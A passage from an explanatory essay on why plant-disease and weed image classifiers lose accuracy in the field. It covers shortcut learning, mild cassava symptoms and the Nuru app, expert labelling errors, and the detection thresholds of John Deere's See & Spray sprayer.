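| Shibuya, eggplant | F1 | 98.9% | 76.3% | 76.0% |
| Paul, rice | F1 | 71.9% | 43.6% | about 50% |

In the first study, the treatment recovered 12.2 of the 57.2 points lost, or about a fifth. In Shibuya's larger study, it made almost no difference overall, and the results for strawberry got slightly worse. Correcting for the distance between camera and leaf, which Shibuya also tried, added 1.2 points for strawberry and 2.6 for cucumber. Shibuya concluded that neither the background nor the distance was the main cause, and that many small causes probably add up.

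Paul's 6.6-point gain narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The collections also shared only two or three labels in each comparison, so the 43.6% before masking was close to chance.

These results are strong evidence against the simplest version of the view, in which models fail because they look at the background. They are weaker evidence against Noyan's version, since the leaf area of an image also carries traces of the photo session. In *Robust Plant Disease Diagnosis with Few Target-Domain Samples*, Nogami, Kagiwada and Iyatomi (2025) suggest that the effect is small because the leaf region itself contains traits specific to each field. Those traits could include the variety and the way symptoms develop as well as the camera and the light, and removing the background can't separate the biological traits from the photographic ones. A better test would be to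 photograph the same leaves with several cameras in different light, and then photograph leaves on many farms with one camera and one kind of light.

Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026), in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection*, tried to remove the shortcut during training by mixing ordinary PlantVillage images with cut-out leaves and with leaves on random backgrounds. The resulting model scored 98.97% on ordinary images, 96.62% on leaves alone and 23.58% on backgrounds alone. A model could score about 16% on backgrounds alone by always choosing the most common of the 15 labels, and the outline of the missing leaf, which often remained visible, could have raised the score further. Molhi and colleagues give no background-only score from before the treatment, so their result doesn't show how much of the shortcut they removed. They also did not test the model in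 a field, so it is unclear whether removing the shortcut would help a grower.

A shortcut can also come from the way people label images. Wang (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset*, examined a collection in which annotators had usually drawn boxes around whole leaves for mosaic virus, but around single lesions for five other diseases. Wang ran a model trained on this collection on 5,156 images of cassava, maize and tomato, and 65.7% of its false detections were "mosaic virus". Retraining with smaller boxes for that label cut false detections on the other crops by 66%. It also lowered the model's average precision for mosaic virus on grape images from 76% to 46%, so the improvement looked like a loss on the ordinary test, though smaller boxes are also harder to match.

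Large boxes were not the whole cause. When Wang enlarged the boxes for black rot to a similar size, the model produced no false detections of black rot on the other crops. Box size affected the strength of the existing shortcut, but what had tied the shortcut to mosaic virus remained unclear.

### Mild and severe cases in the same photographs

The view has most trouble explaining differences between plants that share a photo session. If a grower photographs mild and severe cases of a disease on the same morning, with the same phone and in the same field, any shortcut is equally common in both groups, and a model that relied on it alone would do equally well on both. In the worked example, the model correctly classifies half of the diseased leaves with a spot and half of those without one. In field tests on cassava, however, a model running on a phone did worse on mild symptoms than on pronounced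 ones, a difference that the way the pictures were taken cannot explain.

The cucumber leaf study by Saikawa and colleagues shows both problems. On the training farm, the model was right 97.4% of the time even with the background removed, although the collection included many leaves with early infections, which the team describes as almost indistinguishable from healthy ones. The model was probably using something peculiar to that farm's leaves or photographs.

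On other farms, the model often mistook healthy leaves and early stages of other diseases for powdery mildew. About a quarter of its training images of powdery mildew showed early symptoms, and these images looked much like the leaves it misclassified. A different camera or background would not have made the two groups easier to tell apart.

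## The view that the categories have no sharp visible edge

A third explanation of the gap is based on look-alikes, such as the cucumber leaves with early infections. An image classifier can separate categories only by appearance, but plant pathologists define a disease by its cause, such as a virus or a fungus, and farmers define a weed by what they want to grow. One virus can produce several sets of visible symptoms or none, and a plant that is welcome in one field can be a weed in another. If this is the main problem, better photographs will help only up to a point, because some images that look alike still need different labels.

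Curated images hide the difficulty because the people who collect them pick clear cases. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. For instance, they rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, and they confirm faster that it is a bird. A collection of textbook symptoms contains only the typical cases of a disease. A plant in its first week of infection is less typical but still infected, just as a penguin is still a bird. The presence of the virus sharply separates infected plants from healthy ones, but a camera can't record it.

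The philosopher Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds helps explain why photographs work as well as they do. He describes a kind, such as a species, as a cluster of properties that some underlying mechanism tends to keep together, though a member can lack any one of them. Diseases fit this description. In a viral disease, the virus is the mechanism, and yellow patches, twisted leaves and rotten roots are the cluster. A model that learns the visible part of the cluster will usually be right, but will fail on plants where that part is missing. Weeds as a category don't fit the description, because no mechanism makes them resemble one another.

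### Corn as a weed

Like canola, corn can come up as a volunteer from seed left by the last harvest, often in a soybean field, and the plant's appearance does not show whether to spray it or leave it. University of Minnesota Extension's *When corn becomes a weed* puts soybean yield losses from volunteer corn at 10 to 50%. *Yield Loss and Management of Volunteer Corn in Soybean* (2016) gives a worst case of 71% and notes that people often overlook volunteer corn as a weed.

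Developers can get around this simply by having the model name the species and deciding separately what to do about it. *A Leaf-Level Dataset for Soybean-Cotton Detection and Segmentation* takes this approach and uses a later filter to separate the current crop from the weeds. In *Computer Vision for Volunteer Cotton Detection in a Corn Field*, Yadav, Thomasson and colleagues (2022) trained a model to find stray cotton plants among corn, because the boll weevil, a beetle that attacks cotton, can use them to return to cotton fields. In both cases the model only has to identify the species, because the farmer knows which one belongs in the field.

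The solution fails when crop and weed are the same species. In *Management of Herbicide-Resistant Corn Volunteers in Corn and Soybean*, Singh and Jhala describe farmers replanting after hail or cold ruins part of a cornfield. Plants that survive from the first sowing then become weeds, and about 2,000 to 4,000 of them per acre can reduce the new crop's yield by 7 to 20%. They may even be the same hybrid as the plants around them. Their size or their position between the new rows might distinguish them, but the same plants would have been the crop if the farmer had not replanted.

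Such cases are uncommon, and for most weeds the farmer can supply the missing fact. With a disease, the missing fact is the cause, which the farmer wants the model to find.

### From pronounced symptoms to mild ones

The most detailed evidence comes from cassava, a root crop that hundreds of millions of Africans eat as a staple. Two viral diseases do the most harm. Mosaic disease mottles the leaves and, when severe, twists them. Brown streak disease yellows the leaf veins and rots the roots. The cassava green mite, a pest, speckles the young leaves.

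In *A Mobile-Based Deep Learning Model for Cassava Disease Diagnosis*, Ramcharan, McCloskey and colleagues (2019) tested whether a model trained on the clearest cases could recognise milder ones. Cassava experts selected 2,415 photographs from experimental fields in Tanzania that showed the most severe symptoms of each condition. The team used them to fine-tune a small network that could run on a phone. The network draws a box around each leaflet (a cassava leaf has about six) and gives it one of seven labels.

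For the field trial, also in Tanzania, an expert chose 20 leaves with mild symptoms and 20 with pronounced symptoms for each of mosaic disease, brown streak and mite damage. That made 120 leaves with 742 leaflets. The researchers photographed them with a phone and ran the model on the pictures:

| Images | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images, pronounced symptoms | 94.0% | 67.6% | 79% |
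| Field photographs, pronounced symptoms | 89.6% | 39.3% | 54% |
| Field photographs, mild symptoms | 81.2% | 16.8% | 26% |

The precision figures are averages over the three conditions. The paper's own averages for photographs and video appear to be swapped. On live video from the phone, F1 scores were 48% for pronounced symptoms and 25% for mild ones.

Recall fell much further than precision. The model's diagnoses were still usually correct, but it missed five out of six leaflets with mild symptoms. The app was set to show a box only when the model's confidence reached 85%, which accounts for part of the drop in recall.

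The two drops in the table probably have different causes. Between the first and second rows, severity stayed the same but the camera changed from a Sony compact to a Samsung phone, so the way the pictures were taken may account for much of that loss. Between the second and third rows, almost everything except severity stayed the same. The team used one phone, held it parallel to the leaf, wiped water and dirt off the leaves, and shaded them with an umbrella when the sun was out. Where possible, they kept to one variety for each disease. Light, dirt and camera are therefore unlikely to explain the further drop of more than half in recall.

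Recall fell most for mosaic disease, from 33.6% on leaflets with pronounced symptoms to 4.4% on leaflets with mild ones. For brown streak it fell only from 32.5% to 21.1%. Ramcharan and colleagues attribute the difference to leaf shape. Severe mosaic distorts the leaf, which makes the disease easy to recognise, and the training images were full of distorted leaves. A leaf with mild mosaic is flat with some mottling, and the model often classified it as brown streak. The label "mosaic disease" covers two rather different appearances, and the model had learned one of them. Cassava researchers in the field also have trouble telling mosaic from brown streak.

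This result is also consistent with the coverage view, since the training set left out mild cases by design. The two views differ on the remedy. If coverage is the whole problem, adding photographs of mild cases should fix it. Ramcharan and colleagues recommend adding them, but they warn that collectors may not be able to identify mild cases by eye, because viral diseases resemble one another at that stage. They suggest confirming the labels with PCR, a laboratory test that copies a virus's genetic material until there is enough to detect.

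### What the Nuru app could and could not see

The same research effort produced Nuru, a free phone app that diagnoses cassava without an internet connection. Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru*, tested it on 50 plants, of which 15 had mosaic disease, 15 had brown streak, 15 had mite damage and 5 had no symptoms. Two researchers chose the plants and sorted the diseased ones by appearance. "Intermediate" plants had distinct, evenly spread symptoms, and "mild" plants had fainter symptoms on fewer leaves. "Unclear" plants had symptoms that someone could mistake for another condition, such as a mineral deficiency. The team pointed the phone at six leaves per plant, which gave 30 leaves for each cell of this table:

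| Leaves correctly diagnosed | Intermediate | Mild | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic disease | 83% | 37% | 57% |
| Brown streak disease | 27% | 13% | 23% |
| Green mite damage | 80% | 23% | 63% |

The app did worse on mild symptoms than on unclear ones in every row. It was weakest at telling diseased plants from healthy ones, and confusing one disease with another was a smaller problem.

Some of these answers counted as errors largely because the researchers labelled every leaf of a diseased plant as diseased, including leaves with no symptoms. To test how visible the symptoms were, they showed experts photographs of the same leaves. The experts recognised mosaic disease in all the pictures from mosaic plants, but brown streak in only 74% and mite damage in 76%. Nuru's figures for the same pictures, displayed on a screen, were 52%, 21% and 40%.

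These figures show that the category view can explain only part of Nuru's shortfall. For brown streak, about a quarter of the leaves showed too little for even an expert to identify the disease. But Nuru missed another 53% that the experts got right, so those leaves had visible signs that the model had not learned to use. For mosaic disease, invisible symptoms caused none of the shortfall.

Mrisho and colleagues also compared the app with people. They showed 170 photographs of cassava leaves, for 15 seconds each, to 60 researchers, extension officers (advisers who visit farms) and cassava farmers. Half of each group had training in cassava pests and diseases. Ten experts set the correct answers by consensus.

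| Group | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 86% | 21% |
| Extension officers | 49% | 32% |
| Farmers | 23% | 12% |

The 2018 version of Nuru averaged 40% on these photographs, and the 2020 version averaged 65%, higher than everyone except the trained researchers. The researchers had an advantage because they worked at the institute whose experts had decided the correct answers. By the paper's count, the set also contained no healthy leaves, so nobody lost marks for diagnosing disease in a healthy leaf. Even the ten experts could not properly diagnose four of the pictures.

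The team tested the versions mostly on different phones, which makes them harder to compare. The 2018 version scored between 30% and 54% depending on the phone, even though the photographs were identical, so the camera alone can make a large difference. The team used only one phone model, the Tecno Camon CM, in both years, and the score on that phone doubled from 34% to 68%. The improvement was therefore real, but the published scores combine all levels of severity, and mild cases may have gained less than the rest.

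### Checking the experts in the laboratory

All these scores take an expert's opinion as the ground truth, the answer that a tester treats as correct. Mrisho and colleagues checked that opinion too. Two experts inspected 75 cassava plants of five varieties, looking at one upper and one lower leaf of each, and the laboratory then tested the same leaves for viruses. For mosaic disease, the experts agreed with the laboratory on 71 plants, or 95%. For brown streak they agreed on 61, or 81%:

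| | Virus detected | No virus detected |
|---|---|---|
| Experts saw brown streak | 35 | 5 |
| Experts saw no brown streak | 9 | 26 |

The experts missed 9 of the 44 plants that carried the viruses. Most of the missed plants had latent infections, which cause few symptoms or none. The experts might have caught some of them by looking at more than two leaves.

A model trained on labels like these learns the experts' mistakes. If it copied the experts exactly, it would score 100% against their labels while being wrong about the virus in 14 of the 75 plants. About a quarter of its "healthy" examples would be infected. Because the experts miss infected plants that look healthy, the model consistently learns to classify such plants as healthy. A model can sometimes be more accurate than the experts who labeled its images if their mistakes are random, since random mistakes tend to cancel out over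 many images, but these mistakes are systematic.

The share of hidden infections can be far larger than 9 in 44. Wosula, Shirima and colleagues (2024, *Occurrence and Distribution of Major Cassava Pests and Diseases*) surveyed 60 fields in western Kenya in 2022 and tested leaves from plants at regular intervals, whether or not the plants looked ill. They found brown streak viruses in 35 plants with brown streak symptoms and in 86 of the 556 plants without them. A perfect detector of symptoms would have found 35 of the 121 infected plants, or 29%. The most common variety in the region tolerates brown streak, which may be one reason so many infected plants looked healthy.

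Symptoms can also appear without a detectable virus. This was true of 13.5% of the plants that Wosula and colleagues scored as diseased, and of 24.9% of the symptomatic samples in a survey of the Comoros, *Epidemiological Analysis of Cassava Mosaic and Brown Streak Diseases, and Bemisia tabaci*. Either something else had caused the symptoms or the test had missed the virus. *Risk factors associated with cassava brown streak disease dissemination through seed pathways*, a study from the Democratic Republic of Congo, raises both possibilities, because the symptoms are not specific to the disease and the viruses evolve quickly enough that a test designed for known strains may miss new ones. It adds that a plant's leaves can recover while its roots keep rotting.

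Even laboratory tests need a cutoff. Mrisho's team counted a sample as positive for brown streak if the virus became detectable in fewer than 36 rounds of copying. Since each round at most doubles the material, a sample that needs 37 rounds may hold only slightly less virus than one counted as positive.

Symptoms can also appear weeks after infection. In the growth-chamber trials of *Early detection of plant virus infection using multispectral imaging*, researchers infected cassava plants with a brown streak virus and could not tell them from healthy ones by eye for 21 days. After 28 days, 15% of the infected plants had very mild symptoms on a single leaf. By day 87, all the infected plants had symptoms, though mostly mild ones. For at least the first three weeks, an expert could not have identified the infected plants from ordinary photographs.

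### Why six leaves do better than one

Viral symptoms are spread unevenly over a plant, but a photograph usually shows only a leaf. Brown streak tends to show on the lower leaves and mite damage on the upper ones. Where mosaic disease shows depends on how the plant caught it. In *South West and North Central Nigeria*, a survey of cassava farms, Eni, Efekemo and colleagues (2020) assumed that plants with symptoms only on the upper leaves had caught the virus from whiteflies, and that the others had grown from infected cuttings.

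Mrisho and colleagues therefore tried combining results from several leaves. With only the top leaf, Nuru recognised brown streak in none of the 15 plants that had it. Using three upper leaves raised this to 27%, and using three lower leaves raised it to 53%. With three upper and three lower leaves, it correctly diagnosed 93% of the plants with mosaic disease, 73% of those with brown streak and 93% of those with mite damage. The paper's abstract gives a range of 74 to 88%. The developers then built the six-leaf check into the app.

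The paper does not give the rule for turning six results into one diagnosis, but the numbers suggest it. Suppose that one positive leaf is enough and that errors on different leaves are independent. If the app recognises a fraction p of diseased leaves, it will recognise this fraction of diseased plants:

1 − (1 − p)^6

For brown streak, p was 21%, so the formula gives 76%, close to the 73% the team observed. For mosaic disease and mite damage, it gives over 99%, somewhat above the observed 93%. A rule requiring four positive leaves out of six would have found only about 2% of the brown streak plants, so the app can't have used a majority vote.

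A rule of this kind also increases false alarms, because it clears a plant only if all six leaves pass. Nuru correctly classified about 90% of the leaves on symptom-free plants. If its errors were independent, 0.9^6, or 53%, of healthy plants would be cleared, and the other 47% would be diagnosed with a disease they didn't have.

The errors may not have been independent, since a blemish that causes an error on one leaf may recur on the next. The trial included five symptom-free plants with 30 leaves in total, so 90% accuracy means three errors. If all three fell on one plant, the rule would have cleared four of the five plants, and if they fell on three different plants, it would have cleared two. Mrisho and colleagues report six-leaf results only for diseased plants. False alarms may be rarer in ordinary use, because the app directs users to point the camera at leaves that look unhealthy.

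Checking more leaves can't reveal a latent infection either. The 73% for brown streak refers only to plants in which experts had already seen the disease. If experts find 35 of 44 infected plants, and Nuru recognises 73% of those, it finds about 58% of the infected plants. If hidden infections were as common as in the Kenyan survey, it would find about 21%.

Later evaluations of Nuru are less detailed. Peter McCloskey, its lead engineer, says in PotatoPro's *Smartphone app Nuru helps farmers control potato and sweetpotato diseases* that its diagnoses have improved significantly since the 2020 study. In *Scaling of digital extension tools (PlantVillage NURU app)*, Wosula, Mbilinyi and colleagues (2024) gave 30 extension officers in Tanzania and Zambia the app and found that both the app and the officers often misdiagnosed green mite damage. Green mite damage was one of the two conditions on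 which Nuru had scored 93%, so the small 2020 trial may have overstated its accuracy.

### Would labelled mild cases solve the problem?

One objection to the category view is that a model can learn a boundary that isn't sharp. People learn to recognise mild cases. Trained researchers scored four times as high as untrained ones on Mrisho's photographs, and a training course in western Kenya raised extension officers' scores from 35% to 50%, though it barely helped farmers. A model might also learn to recognise mild cases if it were trained on enough labelled examples.

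How far this works depends on how much the groups overlap, as an invented example shows. Suppose that yellowing, on a scale from 0 to 10, averages 2 on healthy leaves, 3 on mildly diseased leaves and 7 on severely diseased ones, and that individual leaves vary around each average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A model trained on equal numbers of healthy and severe leaves puts its boundary halfway between them, at 4.5. With equal numbers of healthy and mild leaves, the boundary moves to 2.5:

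| | Boundary at 4.5 | Boundary at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases found | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| Mild cases found | 6.7% | 69.1% |
| Healthy leaves cleared | 99.4% | 69.1% |

Labelling the mild cases makes the model ten times as likely to find them, so the reply is partly right. But the model now classifies almost a third of healthy leaves as diseased, and moving the boundary again would only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. To reduce both, the model needs a second feature that separates the groups better, such as the pattern of the yellowing. Experts evidently use such features for mosaic disease, since they recognised it in every photograph. A leaf with a latent infection would have the same average yellowing as a healthy leaf, and if it matched on every other visible feature too, no boundary could separate the two better than chance.

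The false alarms for powdery mildew in the cucumber study by Saikawa and colleagues may reflect this trade-off, although the change of farm could also have contributed. Grading the symptoms would preserve more information than a yes-or-no label. Cassava surveys already score both viral diseases from 1, for no symptoms, to 5. A model could learn these scores, but it would still have to distinguish plants with no symptoms from those scored 2.

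A more radical answer is to label leaves by whether they are infected instead of how they look. Flauzino, Sanli and colleagues (2026), in *Electrochemical lateral flow assay with ELISA-level performance for detecting plant diseases*, developed a test strip for brown streak that a phone reads electronically. The test takes about ten minutes in the field and would cost less than a dollar if produced in large numbers. The team photographed 109 cassava leaves, labelled each by its test result, and fine-tuned a network on 87 of them. The network classified 86% of the other 22 correctly, including an infected leaf and a healthy one that look practically the same.

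The network classified 19 of 22 leaves correctly, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 65% to 97%. If the infected leaves came mostly from certain fields, the network could also have relied on differences between fields instead of signs of disease. Flauzino and colleagues photographed each plant at only one stage and do not claim that the network can detect brown streak before symptoms appear. To test this, they propose photographing and lab-testing the same plants repeatedly, from before the first symptoms to advanced disease.

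## The view that the fault lies in the rule for acting

A fourth explanation of the failures in the field starts from the fact that no boundary can avoid errors when some mildly diseased leaves look like healthy ones. A model's score does harm only when a person or a machine acts on it, so the decision threshold, the score above which a system acts, may matter most on a farm.

Often nobody has chosen the threshold deliberately. A program that returns the more probable of two labels in effect uses a threshold of 50%, which is right only if both kinds of error do equal harm, and on a farm they seldom do. Spraying herbicide on a square metre of clean ground wastes about a cent, while a weed that survives can drop seed and cause trouble for years. On this view, a mediocre model can serve a farmer well and an excellent one can do damage, depending on whether the threshold reflects this difference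 in harm.

Some of the cassava results fit this view. The phone model that Ramcharan and colleagues tested missed most mild cases, partly because of its strict confidence threshold, and Nuru recognised far more diseased plants once its developers combined the results from six leaves. A cleaner test would change only the threshold and keep the same model, camera and plants. Targeted sprayers, which spray only where their cameras detect a weed, allow this test because the operator can change the threshold.

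### How a sprayer decides to open a nozzle

The American machinery maker John Deere has sold a targeted sprayer called See & Spray since 2022. Cameras along the boom photograph the ground as the machine drives. *Commercial sprayer efficiency for application success on targeted weeds* (Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software gives each pixel a probability of being weed, crop or neither. If the probability of "weed" exceeds a threshold, the pixel counts as weed. The computer then locates that spot and opens every nozzle whose droplets can reach it.

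Suppose a pixel on the edge of a small weed is scored as 45% weed, 50% crop and 5% neither. A program that chose the largest share would classify it as crop. Whether the sprayer treats it as weed depends on the sensitivity setting, which has five levels. In 2022 the highest sensitivity used a threshold of 0.4, the medium 0.7 and the lowest 0.9, so only the highest of these three would spray this pixel. At a threshold of zero the machine sprays everything, like an ordinary broadcast sprayer.

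The operator's display shows only the names of the settings. Deere can change the thresholds behind them from year to year, and Avent and colleagues complain that operators don't know what they are.

### Blue dye on 7,164 weeds

In 2022, Avent and colleagues measured the effect of the sensitivity setting in 11 experiments in corn, cotton and soybean fields in Arkansas, Illinois, Indiana, Mississippi and North Carolina. Before each spraying, they marked individual weeds with stakes and recorded each one's species, height, width and position. They mixed blue dye into the herbicide, sprayed each plot either broadcast or at one of three sensitivity settings, and then checked every marked weed for dye.

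The team marked 7,971 weeds and analysed 7,164, from 21 species. Most of the others were excluded because the sprayer had never missed their species or because too few plants were available. The team also left out all weeds larger than 25.4 cm, none of which the sprayer had missed. The analysis therefore concentrates on plants that are harder to hit.

The weeds of most concern were Palmer amaranth and waterhemp, two pigweeds that have become resistant to many herbicides. For pigweeds 2.5 cm tall and wide, growing between soybean rows, the chance of treatment was 91.1% at the highest sensitivity, 73.3% at the medium and 53.2% at the lowest. Lowering the sensitivity on the same machine, with the same software, thus raised the share of missed plants from 9% to 47%, which is the most direct evidence for this view.

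In the statistical analysis, the threshold was a better predictor of whether the sprayer hit a weed than the weed's species, width, position or height. This is partly because the analysis included the broadcast plots, which had a threshold of zero, so the threshold varied over almost its whole possible range. The crop and the number of weeds per square metre made no significant difference.

### Working out one weed's chances

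Avent and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how several factors affect a yes-or-no outcome. It works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If p is the probability that a weed gets sprayed, the model is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b0 + b1 × threshold + b2 × width + b3 × height + b4 × weed density + terms for position, crop and weed group

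The computer chooses the constants (b0, b1 and so on) that make the observed hits and misses most probable. Because the effects add up on the logarithmic scale, each one multiplies the odds. An extra centimetre of height multiplies them by about 1.07, and an extra centimetre of width by about 1.15. For a pigweed that grows from 2.5 to 5 cm in both directions, at medium sensitivity, the calculation runs as follows:

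- Odds at 2.5 cm: 0.733 / 0.267 = 2.75
- Effect of growth: 1.07^2.5 × 1.15^2.5 = 1.68
- Odds at 5 cm: 2.75 × 1.68 = 4.6
- Probability at 5 cm: 4.6 / 5.6 = 82%

The sensitivity setting has a much larger effect. Raising it from lowest to highest multiplies the odds that a weed is treated by nine, about the same effect as 10.6 cm of growth in both height and width. At the lowest setting, a pigweed would have to reach 13 cm to be treated as reliably as a 2.5 cm one at the highest. By then spraying might not help, because weeds over 8 cm are hard to kill with glufosinate, the main herbicide in the soybean and cotton plots. Palmer amaranth can grow by up to 29 cm in a week, so a plant missed on one pass may be too big to kill by the next.

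The same threshold also protects unequally against different weeds. The pigweed row in this table comes from Avent and colleagues, and the other two rows follow from their odds ratios for weeds of the same size and position:

| Weed, 2.5 cm tall and wide | Highest sensitivity (0.4) | Medium (0.7) | Lowest (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morningglories | 97% | 91% | 80% |
| Pigweeds | 91% | 73% | 53% |
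| Yellow nutsedge | 81% | 54% | 32% |

Yellow nutsedge has thin, upright leaves that expose little surface to an overhead camera. The sprayer treats morningglories at medium sensitivity about as reliably as it treats pigweeds at the highest sensitivity. A farmer who judges the setting by how reliably it treats morningglories could therefore leave many of the resistant pigweeds unsprayed.

Avent and colleagues suggest that the operator could enter a weed size instead, and the machine could choose a threshold that gives at least a 90% chance of treatment. By their model, that threshold would be about 0.43 for a 2.5 cm pigweed and 0.55 for a 5 cm one.

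The figures come from a ten-nozzle prototype, and Deere has updated the system since 2022. Deere and its subsidiary Blue River Technology, which developed See & Spray, paid for the research, and three of the twelve authors work for Blue River. The blue dye shows only that herbicide reached a plant, whether or not the software had detected it. The nozzles spray in a wide fan and several open at once, so some weeds were dyed because the software had detected a neighbour. Avent and colleagues think this probably inflated the hit rates, in which case the software missed more weeds than the table shows.

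### The costs behind a threshold

A farmer can derive the right threshold from two costs. Let s be the cost of spraying a clean patch of ground, and m the cost of leaving a weed unsprayed, after subtracting the herbicide saved. If a patch contains a weed with probability p, spraying it brings an expected loss of (1 − p) × s, and leaving it brings an expected loss of p × m. Spraying is the better choice when

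p × m > (1 − p) × s, which is the same as p > s / (s + m)

Read backwards, the formula gives the costs at which each threshold would be right:

| Threshold | Cost of a missed weed, compared with spraying a clean patch |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 times as much |
| 0.5 | the same |
| 0.7 | 0.43 times as much |
| 0.9 | 0.11 times as much |

The lowest sensitivity thus makes sense only if wasting herbicide on a clean patch is nine times as bad as missing a weed.

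Prices from a soybean trial in Arkansas show how unlikely this is. According to the accepted manuscript, *Weed population impacts using targeted herbicide applications with See and Spray* (2025), the herbicides for the first spraying after the crop emerged cost $106.73 per hectare, or 1.1 cents per square metre. Deere also charged $12.36 per hectare for ground the machine did not spray, so spraying a clean square metre saved about a tenth of a cent in fees. If each decision concerns one square metre, s is therefore a little under one cent. A threshold of 0.9 would be right if a missed weed cost a tenth of a cent, and a threshold of 0.4 if it cost 1.4 cents. If a surviving pigweed cost the farmer 10 cents in later years, the threshold should be below 0.09, which is far more sensitive than the highest setting.

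The consequences of an error differ from farm to farm. In a crop bred to tolerate the herbicide, a false alarm wastes some spray but does the crop little harm. With a mechanical weeder, a false alarm can destroy a crop plant, which raises s and therefore the threshold. A miss can also matter little. Avent and colleagues recommend the lowest sensitivity for special cases, such as when the farmer has already broadcast one herbicide against small weeds and wants to add a second only on the large ones.

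### When a score is not a probability

The formula works only if the scores are true probabilities, meaning that 40% of the patches that score 0.4 contain weeds. Statisticians call such scores calibrated, and training on photographs does not guarantee calibration. In the invented example of the dark and pale backgrounds, the model's scores in the field were far too close to 0 or 1, so a threshold calculated from costs would be badly wrong.

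Label shift can make even calibrated scores inaccurate. Suppose the scores are correct where one green patch in ten is a weed, and the farmer drives into a field where half are weeds. The odds of "weed" are then nine times as high, so a patch with a score of 0.4 has an 86% chance of being a weed. The medium setting, with its threshold of 0.7, would still not spray it. In a cleaner field, the scores are too high, so the same threshold wastes more herbicide.

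See & Spray applies its threshold to pixels, but the costs concern whole plants. A large weed covers thousands of pixels, any of which might exceed the threshold, while a seedling covers only a few. This may be one reason the machine misses small weeds more often. Because of this mismatch between pixels and plants, a setting of 0.9 does not show that Deere considers a missed weed nearly harmless. The safest way to choose a threshold is to try several on real fields and add up the costs, including those that appear only in later seasons.

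### Three seasons in an Arkansas soybean field

Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues (2025) ran a field trial in Keiser, Arkansas, from 2022 to 2024, reported in *Weed population impacts using targeted herbicide applications with a precision sprayer*. They divided a soybean field into plots 67 metres long and assigned six plots to each of three treatments. Every plot received the same broadcast herbicide at planting. The treatments differed in the two later sprayings each year, which used broadcast spraying, See & Spray at its highest sensitivity, or See & Spray at its lowest. Each plot kept its treatment for all three years, so weeds that escaped could affect the next season's results.

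| Average over three years | Broadcast | Highest sensitivity | Lowest sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area sprayed, first pass | 100% | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Area sprayed, second pass | 100% | 49.3% | 48.1% |
| Palmer amaranth left at harvest, per hectare | 268 | 343 | 1,380 |
| Soybean yield, kg per hectare | 4,220 | 4,350 | 4,480 |
| Cost of the two sprayings, per hectare | $227.22 | $140.89 | $118.57 |

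The highest sensitivity setting cut costs by more than a third and left only slightly more Palmer amaranth than broadcast spraying. The lowest setting saved another $22 per hectare but left four times as many plants, all capable of producing seed. The lowest setting saved herbicide only on the first pass. On the second, it sprayed almost as much ground as the highest setting, probably because it had more and larger weeds to detect.

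The consequences grew each year. In the plots with the lowest sensitivity, the number of weeds present at spraying rose from 867 per hectare in 2022 to 2,870 in 2023 and 11,300 in 2024, an average increase of 262% a year. In the other plots, weeds increased by 67% a year, which the accepted manuscript describes as not statistically significant.

The better-known figure, 280%, comes from Lovett (2025), *Precision agriculture research measures effectiveness of See & Spray technology*, a University of Arkansas report that appeared eight months before the paper. The report also puts the herbicide saving at 43 to 59%, in line with the areas in the table. But it describes the 280% as the yearly increase in weed seeds in the soil in one place and in Palmer amaranth plants in another. The published 262% is the increase in growing weeds of all species, most of them Palmer amaranth, so the 280% was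 probably an earlier estimate of the same increase.

To estimate the number of seeds in the soil, the team took samples in 2022 and 2024 and counted the Palmer amaranth that germinated in a greenhouse. In the plots with the lowest sensitivity, the count rose from 634 to 2,880 per square metre, about 4.5 times as many after three seasons. That is an increase of about 66% a year, far below 280%. The count also doubled in the broadcast plots, from 780 to 1,563, and almost tripled at the highest sensitivity, from 569 to 1,645. Some of these seeds may have come from neighbouring plots, since Palmer amaranth can spread more than 5 metres in a year.

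Whether the lowest setting was a mistake depends on what the extra weeds will cost. It saved $22.32 per hectare compared with the highest setting and left 1,037 more Palmer amaranth plants at harvest. Without counting yield, it therefore paid off only if each extra plant costs the farmer less than about 2 cents in later years. Yield favours the lowest setting, whose plots produced significantly more soybeans than the broadcast plots. Avent and colleagues suggest that the crop grew better where it had less herbicide to break down, but they find the gain hard to explain and doubt that it justifies the extra weed seeds. Jason Norsworthy, who led the research, told Lovett that the high-sensitivity setting is best in most scenarios.

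The increase had another cause besides missed weeds. The first spray also contained S-metolachlor, a herbicide that stays in the soil and stops later seedlings. The sprayer applied it only where it detected weeds, so the plots sprayed at the lowest sensitivity had the most unprotected soil. At the second spraying, those plots had 4,310 newly emerged weeds per hectare, compared with 989 at the highest sensitivity and 840 after broadcast spraying. A farmer who broadcast the soil herbicide and used targeted spraying only for the other chemicals might have seen a smaller difference between the settings.

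The trial took place in one field, and Blue River helped pay for it. The machine was again a small prototype, but in each of the three years its detection software matched what Deere sold that year, so the results do not depend only on the 2022 version.

### Trials of other sprayers and newer machines

According to Robotics and Automation News (2025), Deere says that its customers used its targeted spraying system, See & Spray, on more than 5 million acres in 2025 and reduced their use of non-residual herbicides by nearly 50% on average. Figures like these show only the savings, and judging a threshold also requires knowing how many weeds survived.

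University trials have often found that targeted spraying kills as many weeds as broadcast spraying. *Targeted weed management with precision sprayers in corn and soybean* (Leise, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports Nebraska trials of a Greeneye sprayer in corn and a See & Spray in soybean. The Greeneye sprayer used 87 to 94% less of the targeted herbicides and controlled 99% of the Palmer amaranth, the same as broadcast spraying. The See & Spray came within three percentage points of the control achieved by broadcast spraying for every weed.

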